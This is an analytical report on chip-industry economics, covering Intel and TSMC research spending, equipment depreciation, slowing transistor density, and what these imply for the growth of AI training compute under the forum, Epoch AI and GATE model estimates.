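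Intel's manufacturing business is still losing money. Its operating loss was $2.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 on sales of $5.8 billion, nearly all of them to Intel's own product groups. The loss narrowed to $1.9 billion in the third quarter, according to Hsiao (2026), *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*. Intel's overall gross margin reached 43% that quarter, but the company forecast 37.1% for the fourth, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026).

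If research and overheads stay near their second-quarter level, that forecast implies an operating margin of about 8%. Intel's research spending is still well above the ceiling implied by the 20% margin its investors once expected. The warning rule would now fail to flag this, because it sets the required margin at the lowest three-year average from the previous decade. Intel's losses in 2024 and 2025 have pushed that average below zero, so almost any research budget would pass. A better rule would use the required margin from a firm's last healthy period.

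Whether the test works in this case depends on 14A. The 2022 warning was partly right, since Intel had planned to have 18A ready in late 2024 and brought it to volume production at the start of 2026, though Intel could argue that "ready" never meant products on sale. If 14A arrives in 2028 with the promised density, Intel will have run short of money, received more and returned to its schedule. Its finances improved because of new shareholders and AI demand, not because 14A was easier to develop, so the case is unusually useful for separating the effect of funding from that of technical difficulty.

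### Longer depreciation as a sign

Intel has twice spread the cost of its wafer-processing equipment over more years, from four to five in early 2016 and from five to eight in January 2023.

The second change had a large effect on Intel's accounts. Figures that edgar.tools compiled from Intel's filings show that depreciation fell from $11.1 billion in 2022 to $7.8 billion in 2023, although Intel was building more factories than ever. Intel expected the change to add about $2.5 billion to its gross profit that year, or 4.6% of revenue. Its reported gross margin of 40% would otherwise have been about 35%. The change also lowered reported research spending by about $0.4 billion, because laboratories use such machines too. It therefore raised the ceiling and lowered research intensity without any improvement in Intel's technology.

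Intel made its first depreciation change about six months after announcing the 10-nanometre delay, too late to be of much use as a warning. The change did confirm that the company expected a slower pace to last, while its managers still talked of returning to two-year nodes. A change in depreciation needs an auditor's agreement, so it may be more credible than a speech about the future.

Intel's 2023 move to a longer equipment life is more ambiguous, because its profits had just collapsed and it had a strong reason to want higher ones. Equipment can also last longer because customers keep buying chips from older nodes, which is good for a foundry. A longer life is therefore only weak evidence of a slowdown. TSMC has kept a five-year life for most of its machines while its density gains shrank, so an unchanged life is no evidence against a slowdown.

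### What the AI boom has done to research budgets

TSMC's revenue is growing much faster than its research spending. Its *Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025 show revenue up 32% and research spending up 21%. In the first half of 2026, revenue was 36% higher than a year earlier and research spending was 20% higher. Research intensity, the share of revenue spent on research, fell from 7.1% in 2024 to 6.5% in 2025 and 5.9% in the first half of 2026, even though research spending is at a record high.

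Nvidia's accounts show the same effect over a longer period. Its research spending rose from $1.4 billion in the financial year ending January 2015 to $12.9 billion in the year ending January 2025, but fell as a share of revenue from 29% to 10%.

TSMC's research spending grew more slowly than its sales, whereas a strict budget-share rule would have kept the two growing at the same rate. Each 1% of extra revenue went with about 0.6% to 0.7% of extra research spending, a little less than the 0.75% that Nathan Associates estimated for the industry. Research work grew by less than the spending did, because TSMC shares its profits with its employees and counts its researchers' bonuses as research spending. A very profitable year therefore raises the research budget even if the company adds no engineers.

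Under the just-enough argument, firms should keep most of a windfall as profit, and TSMC has. Its gross profit in the first half of 2026 was NT$571 billion higher than a year earlier, while its research spending was NT$23 billion higher, about 4% of the increase in gross profit.

The money has gone into factories. TSMC plans capital spending of $60–64 billion for 2026, about 35% of revenue, which is close to its share in the previous two years. According to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a report on the company's October call with investors, TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way and has brought forward production at its second Arizona plant to the third quarter of 2027.

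TSMC's development of new nodes has not sped up. In April 2025 the company announced that its A14 node would go into production in 2028. In October 2026, after a year and a half of exceptional profits, it still expected risk production in 2027 and volume production in 2028. More customers are helping to develop A14 than helped with the 2-nanometre node at the same stage, but the promised density gain has not grown.

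TSMC also plans to wait until 2030 to start using the next generation of lithography machines, known as High-NA, which print finer patterns. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors that the machines would by then be mature and cheap enough for volume production, and denied that adopting them later than competitors would be a disadvantage. The delay is consistent with TSMC seeing no reward for running ahead of schedule.

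It is too early to conclude that extra research has no effect. With a lag of two to four years, research paid for in 2025 and 2026 should influence nodes that arrive between 2027 and 2030, so A14 is an early test at best. Other factors might also keep TSMC from speeding up. It has no close rival at the leading edge. Its customers are short of chips, and a new factory relieves a shortage sooner than a denser node does. Some steps in developing a process may also take a fixed time regardless of spending.

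ASML's planned output and orders suggest that the shortage of capacity will last. Nordqvist (2026), in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, reports that ASML's planned output will fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028. ASML had already planned to raise its capacity for current types of lithography machine by about 30% in 2027, according to 金融界, and some customers have begun to discuss orders for 2029 and 2030. Engineers at ASML and its customers have to install these machines, which may leave them less time to develop new ones.

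For now, 2-nanometre production is growing quickly. It made up 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, its first significant share, according to 张, in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*. Gross margin fell 1.3 points that quarter, to 66.4%, which Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes to the new node. Intel's 18A had a similar effect because its wafers still cost more to make than those of the older nodes. Such a dip is normal when a node starts and is not a sign that research is becoming unaffordable.

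TSMC could keep up its current research spending even if the boom ended. If its revenue and gross margin fell back to their 2024 levels while research spending stayed at its early 2026 pace of about NT$282 billion a year, research would rise to 9.7% of revenue and the operating margin would be about 43%. In a real slump, underused factories would push the margin lower, but TSMC would have to lose most of its profit before it came under pressure to cut research.

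## What a slowdown in chip scaling would do to AI compute

TSMC's plans imply that transistor density will grow only a few per cent a year for the rest of the decade. Denser chips fit more computation onto each piece of silicon, but recent growth in AI compute has come more from developers buying more chips and running them for longer. A slowdown in density would therefore reduce the growth of AI compute less now than it will once chip output and budgets grow more slowly.

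### How much of the growth comes from density

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an AI model. In the discussion under Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), an essay on an internet forum, one commenter split it up as follows:

training compute = speed per unit of chip area × chip area made × share of the chips used in one training run × length of the run

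Speed per unit of area grows because chips get denser and because designers get more computation from each transistor. Rough estimates in the discussion put yearly growth at 1.25× for density, 1.1× for design, 1.65× for chip area made and 1.5× for the share. If the length of the run stays constant, training compute grows by

1.25 × 1.1 × 1.65 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4 times a year

If density growth drops from 1.25× to 1.10× a year and nothing else changes, training compute grows about 3.0× a year. After five years, it is 47% lower than it would have been ((1.10 ÷ 1.25)^5 ≈ 0.53). Developers reach the original five-year level only about seven months late, because compute is still tripling every year.

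The same loss matters more when the other factors grow slowly:

| Yearly growth in chip area made | Yearly growth in share | Total with density at 1.25× | Total with density at 1.10× | Density's part of the original growth | Delay after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.65× | 1.5× | 3.4× | 3.0× | 18% | 7 months |
| 1.3× | none | 1.8× | 1.6× | 38% | 17 months |
| none | none | 1.4× | 1.2× | 70% | 40 months |

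Compute after five years is 47% lower in every row. In the last row, however, factories make the same area of AI chips each year, so developers can catch up only by waiting for better chips, which takes more than three years. (Density's part is calculated with logarithms, because the factors multiply. In the first row it is ln 1.25 ÷ ln 3.4.)

### What the measurements show

Training compute has grown faster than the forum estimates suggest. *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of measurements by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts growth for the largest language models at 5× a year since 2020. Much of the difference comes from longer training runs, because the forum estimate held run length constant. Epoch AI found that since 2018 run length had grown 1.53× a year, the number of chips 1.69× and the speed of each chip 1.41×.

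Other measurements can replace most of the forum figures. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5× a year since 2024. Epoch AI finds that chip speed at a fixed 16-bit precision grows 36% a year. Dividing 2.5 by 1.36 gives growth of about 1.8× a year in the number of chips.

The share of chips going to the leading developers is also rising. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4× a year through 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled that year. OpenAI's share therefore grew about 1.3×.

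| Factor | Forum estimate | Measured yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Density and chip design | 1.4× | 1.36× |
| Chip output | 1.65× | about 1.8× |
| Share of the world's AI chips | 1.5× | about 1.3× |
| Length of the training run | held constant | 1.53× |
| Product | 3.4× | about 5× |

The measured factors multiply to about the measured total, but partly by coincidence. They cover different periods, and OpenAI's share of the world's chips is not the share it uses in one training run. Chips have also grown larger, so part of the 36% should be counted under output. With these figures, a drop in density growth from 1.25× to 1.10× a year would lower total growth from about 5.1× to 4.5× a year. After five years, developers would be about five months behind where they would have been without the slowdown.

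### When slower density will reach AI chips

Density at the newest nodes is already growing by less than 10% a year. TSMC's planned move from 2 nanometres to A14 would increase density by roughly 6% a year. TSMC (2026) says that A13, due a year after A14, will reduce chip area by 6%, which is about the same pace.

This has not yet affected AI chips because their designers adopt new nodes late. Nvidia made its Blackwell chips on a refined version of TSMC's 5-nanometre node, and its new Rubin chips use the 3-nanometre node, which TSMC introduced in 2022–23. Nvidia says Rubin has 336 billion transistors, about 62% more than the latest Blackwell chip, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*. Both chips consist of two pieces of silicon close to the largest size a lithography machine can print, so most of the increase probably comes from higher density. The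 transistor count grew about 27% a year over the two years between the generations.

The next node changes will increase density by less. The 2-nanometre node is only about 1.15 times as dense as the 3-nanometre node, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* gives a further gain of 7% to 10% for TSMC's A16 node, due in 2027. An AI chip that moved directly from 3 nanometres to A16 would therefore gain about 25% in density. If the move took two years, that would be 11% to 13% a year, so the 1.10× case is a reasonable guide to AI chips in the late 2020s.

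### Using more silicon instead

Developers can make up for slower density growth by using more silicon. If density grew 1.10× a year instead of 1.25×, a chip with the planned computing power would need about 1.9 times the planned logic area after five years.

That would add less to the cost of an AI chip than it might seem, because logic is a small share of component cost. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 memory made up 63% of component cost, packaging 15% and logic 13%. If the extra area raised the cost of logic and packaging by 90% each, total component cost would rise by about 25%. The chip's price would rise by a smaller percentage if Nvidia absorbed some of the increase. This estimate assumes that silicon costs the same per unit of area, but processing costs have been rising.

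More silicon also needs more electricity, but newer nodes still reduce power use. A14 should use 25% to 30% less power than the 2-nanometre node at the same speed. That is a saving of about 10% a year, so energy efficiency is improving faster than density.

Extra logic silicon helps only if factories can also supply the memory and packaging to go with it. Each AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, made of stacks of memory chips placed beside the logic, and advanced packaging to connect the memory to the logic. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of both this memory and this packaging, but only about 12% of its leading-edge logic. They could get more logic by outbidding phone and PC makers, but there was little memory or packaging left to buy.

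Packaging limited AI chip output in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC then expanded its packaging lines, and memory became the tighter limit. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027, and some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at the memory maker SK Hynix. Epoch AI also expects leading-edge logic to become scarcer as chips such as Rubin move to 3 nanometres. Slower gains in transistor density would worsen that shortage, because each unit of computing power would take more of the scarce wafers.

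TSMC is preparing to build larger chips as well as denser ones. It plans to produce a package in 2028 that holds about ten large computing dies (separate pieces of silicon) and 20 stacks of memory. Speed per package could then rise several times without any gain in density. Anyone tracking speed per package would miss a slowdown in chip scaling, so speed per unit of silicon area is the better measure.

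Memory may hold back AI more than logic density does. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 Nvidia chips released since 2007. Among each year's fastest chips, 16-bit computing speed grew 69% a year, but memory bandwidth grew only 30%. Memory capacity per dollar grew less than 6% a year. A chip that waits for data gains little from extra transistors, so slower growth in density may not affect programmes that depend heavily on moving data.

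### How much computation a dollar buys

Training compute can also be split by money:

training compute = spending on the run × computation per dollar

Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5× a year and that price-performance, the computing speed bought per dollar, grows 1.49×. Multiplied together, these imply that training compute grows about 5.2× a year, close to the measured 5×. This breakdown does not require knowing how many chips factories make, but it does not separate the effect of transistor density from other changes in price-performance.

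Epoch AI calculated the 49% yearly gain in price-performance from sales of 24 kinds of AI chip between 2023 and 2025, corrected for inflation. It multiplied each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so that switching to less precise arithmetic does not count as progress. The 90% confidence interval is wide, from 36% to 66%, because price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as customers switched to Blackwell chips.

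Computation per dollar also grew 49% a year over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, offers about 37 times as much per dollar as its P100 from 2016. Other estimates are lower. Epoch AI earlier found gains of 30% a year across leading AI chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that launch prices of Nvidia's fastest chips rose 23% a year, so the chips' 16-bit speed per dollar grew about 37% a year before correcting for inflation.

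All of these rates exceed what density alone would give, partly because designers specialised their chips for AI. From 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, these and an earlier change to 16-bit hardware raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. Designers cannot repeat a change like that often. Epoch AI earlier estimated that raw operations per second, without tensor cores or lower precision, grew about 20% a year. That rate may be a better guide to growth once the easy specialisation is finished.

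Prices also include Nvidia's profit, so price-performance can change when the technology does not. In Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e, an AI chip Google designs for its own data centres, gives about 2.5 times as much computation per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. This is partly because Epoch AI used the price Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin. If competition reduced that margin, price-performance could keep rising for several years while density stalled. In 2026, however, shortages raised the hourly price of renting AI chips by about 30%, so customers who rented got less for their money even as the chips improved.

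### What happens when budgets stop growing

Nesov's essay describes what happens to AI if spending levels off while hardware keeps improving. It compares the computers used for the largest training runs: about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2022, about 100,000 faster H100s in 2024, and a planned 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026. Their computing speed rises about 160-fold over those four years, or 3.55× a year.

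He estimated that the cost of such a system rises 2.35× a year, reaching about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He thought the 2028 amount was just possible, but did not think anyone would pay the 2030 amount unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. If spending stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as price-performance, which he put at 1.4× a year. Training systems would have become about 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

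That date depends heavily on hardware progress:

| Yearly growth in price-performance | Years for a 2,000-fold increase on a fixed budget |
|---|---|
| 1.49× (measured, 2023–2025) | 19 |
| 1.4× (Nesov) | 23 |
| 1.2× | 42 |

If yearly chip improvement slowed from 1.4× to 1.2×, a 2,000-fold increase in AI compute would take almost two decades longer with constant budgets. While budgets are still growing 2.35× a year, the delay would be only about a year.

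So far, AI hardware has kept up with Nesov's projection. He projected a 2026 system with the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s, and the largest known AI data centre now has the equivalent of 1.5 million. His 2028 projection of about 15 million H100 equivalents looks harder to meet, since Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million in January 2028. Developers could still get closer to that figure later that year or by training across several sites.

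Spending on compute is also still growing, at 4× a year for Anthropic and 3× a year for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

But developers can't keep growing indefinitely by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and grow a third faster than the industry, they reach 40% in about two and a half years and 80% in five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world makes AI chips. According to Epoch AI, sustaining 4× growth would then require more than doubling worldwide AI investment every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

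Training runs cannot keep getting longer either, because a developer who trains for too long ends up with outdated chips and methods. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Developers may therefore run out of these other sources of growth at about the time AI chips reach the slower nodes.

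### Would flat spending slow the hardware too?

Nesov assumed that price-performance would keep growing after budgets stopped growing. A commenter objected that chip makers pay for research out of chip sales, and that each improvement takes more research than the one before. The commenter argued that if spending on chips levelled off, research would too, and gains in hardware efficiency would "drop to near zero". AI compute would then stop growing, because neither budgets nor price-performance would be rising. The commenter allowed that sales of phones and other products might pay for enough research to keep transistor density growing.

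Nesov replied that he was using the trend as a starting point for predictions and was not confident that it would last. He thought the doubling of transistors on a single die had mostly stopped, but price-performance had kept improving, even though people at any given time found it hard to say what would sustain the trend. He said the next gains might come from packaging, which can reduce the cost of everything around the chip. Research also takes years to produce results, he said, so spending in the 2020s could still improve the chips of the 2030s. He agreed that if price-performance did stall, the slowdown in AI would be worse than he had described.

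Inflation-adjusted spending on chip research stayed roughly flat for about ten years after 2000, yet transistor counts kept growing at close to their old rate. That is strong evidence against a sudden fall to zero. But the rapid growth in single-processor performance did end, even though people in 2000 could have made Nesov's argument about it.

Flat spending on AI would not force TSMC to freeze its research, which takes only a small share of its revenue. TSMC might still choose to freeze it, because a denser node earns less when sales are not growing. The most likely result is a gradual slowdown, although a crash in AI spending could do more damage than a plateau.

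Commenters also disagreed about how much lower profit margins would help. If demand for AI chips stopped growing, competition might force Nvidia to charge less, and the same budget would buy more computation, though this gain would come only once. Nesov estimated that avoidable margins make up at most about 60% of the cost of a training system. Removing them all would save 2.8 of the roughly 22 years. Another estimate in the comments was that Nvidia's margin is only about a quarter of the cost of a data centre, so removing it would save less than one year.

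The commenter who had estimated chip output expected growth to slow but continue, with chip area growing 1.3× a year and speed per unit of area 1.2×, or about 1.55× a year combined. Nesov reached almost the same figure after allowing the largest companies' budgets to grow 1.1× a year, and moved his date for the second 2,000-fold increase from 2050 to 2045. Their agreement only mildly supports the figure, because each chose inputs by judgement and adjusted them during the discussion.

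### Chip research in the GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives a way to estimate how much flat research would slow the hardware. It calculates progress in hardware from research spending:

growth rate of *H* = θ × *H*^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ

*H* is hardware efficiency, the number of operations a year that one dollar of hardware can perform. The exponent λ, the "returns" parameter, measures how much progress speeds up when firms spend more. The exponent φ measures how much harder each further improvement is, and θ is a constant set so that the equation matches today's growth of 27.5% a year.

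The default for research spending is $100 billion a year. Epoch AI started with Intel's 2022 research budget of $17.5 billion and assumed that about 100 firms do significant hardware research, with the second-largest budget half of Intel's, the third-largest a third, and so on. The total is about $91 billion, which Epoch AI rounded up. The method is crude, but the result is close to the industry's actual research spending of $98.8 billion in 2023. It covers every kind of chip, including many that have little to do with AI.

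The default for λ is 0.14. It starts from 0.4, an estimate of how much extra human work speeds up the improvement of Stockfish, a chess program. Epoch AI chose Stockfish because it had by far the best data. It then multiplied 0.4 by 0.35 to allow for the fact that spending more money does not add researchers in proportion:

0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14

One of the main assumptions about chip research, the value of λ, comes from an estimate for the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish programmers can test a change on ordinary computers, while chip engineers need factories and machines that take years to build. Epoch AI calls the estimate a weak anchor and lets users set λ anywhere from 0.0625 to 1.

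The choice makes a large difference. The table shows how growth in hardware efficiency would change at once if research spending changed from its starting level:

| λ | Spending halves | Spending doubles | Spending rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | 26% | 29% | 32% |
| 0.14 (default) | 25% | 30% | 38% |
| 1 | 14% | 55% | 275% |

With the default, even halving research spending barely slows hardware progress. The assumed starting budget of $100 billion matters much less. If θ is adjusted to keep today's growth at 27.5%, starting from $10 billion or $1 trillion gives the same results for any percentage change in spending. The starting budget changes only the effect of a given dollar amount, since an extra $10 billion would double a $10 billion budget but add 1% to a $1 trillion one.

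For the question of flat AI spending, φ matters more than λ. If research spending never grows, λ has no further effect, and progress slows only because improvements get harder. Leaving aside physical limits, growth after ten years would be

27.5% ÷ (1 + φ × 0.275 × 10)

With the default φ of 0.0769, growth falls to about 23%. It falls to 27% at the lowest allowed φ (0.01) and to 7% at the highest (1). The fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured implies a φ of about 0.19 and growth of about 18%. GATE also slows progress as hardware approaches a maximum efficiency, set by default at 100,000 times today's. This lowers the default result from 23% to about 19%.

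Only the most pessimistic settings come close to the commenter's claim that progress would almost stop within a few years. But keeping growth at 27.5% requires research spending to keep rising, by about 15% a year with the default settings (27.5% × 0.0769 ÷ 0.14).

That 15% may be too high, because Epoch AI used one value of λ to calculate φ and a lower one in the equation itself. It calculated φ from the original λ of 0.4 and an estimate that hardware improves by 5.2% for each 1% increase in research (0.4 ÷ 5.2 = 0.0769). With λ lowered to 0.14 in the equation, the model's hardware improves by only 1.8% for each 1% increase in research spending. If the 5.2% estimate was already based on money rather than people, research would need to grow only about 5% a year.

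Changes in *H* also take time to affect AI. In GATE, better hardware improves only newly bought chips, while better software improves every chip already in use. Because 30% of the old stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year, a slowdown in chip improvement would take several years to show fully in the world's total computing power.

### AI as a chip researcher

AI could offset a slowdown in chip scaling by doing some of the research. In 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that faster computers had barely sped up chip progress, since engineers had used them for decades while new chips kept arriving at about the same pace. He thought this was because human researchers did the hard thinking, and their brains were no faster than before. He expected progress to speed up much more if AI did the thinking, because better chips would then make the researchers themselves faster.

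The steady pace is weaker evidence than it seems, because each new chip was harder to design than the last. Faster computers may have been necessary just to maintain that pace.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, has analysed the feedback loop that Yudkowsky had in mind, in which AI improves chip technology and better chips run more or faster AI researchers, which then improve the chips again. Forethought distinguishes this from feedback through better AI software and through building more chip factories. It expects software to respond fastest, because developers can use a better algorithm at once but have to wait for factories to make a better chip.

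GATE's equation shows when better chips would make chip progress accelerate. Suppose firms spend a fixed amount on computers that run AI researchers, so that research effort grows in proportion to *H*. The growth rate then changes as *H*^(λ − φ), so progress accelerates if λ is larger than φ. The default λ is only slightly larger, and a tenfold improvement in chips would raise the growth rate by 16%. With the original λ of 0.4, which is based on research input measured in work rather than money, the same improvement would double the growth rate. The higher value may be more suitable if AI can replace researchers, but not if the wait for machines and test chips is the main limit on research.

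Chip manufacturing involves some unavoidable waiting. Epoch AI puts the time from making a logic die to shipping the finished chip at about 16 weeks, and GATE cites estimates of 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of building a chip factory to production. AI could reduce the number of trials engineers need, but each remaining trial would still take months. Chip design should benefit from AI sooner than manufacturing, because engineers can do more of it on computers.

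The measured gains so far are small. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, its AI system for improving algorithms, had found a way to remove unneeded bits from an arithmetic circuit in an upcoming TPU. AlphaEvolve's larger gains came from software: it recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources through better scheduling, and sped up one routine in the training of Gemini models by 23%, which shortened training by 1%. Nvidia has also used its Blackwell chips to speed up the design of Rubin and its successor, but the time saved on one design task is weak evidence of how much sooner the finished chip will arrive.

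TSMC's dates for new nodes show no acceleration yet. AI that became useful for process research in 2026 would probably affect nodes due around 2030, because engineers have already settled most of the technology for earlier nodes.
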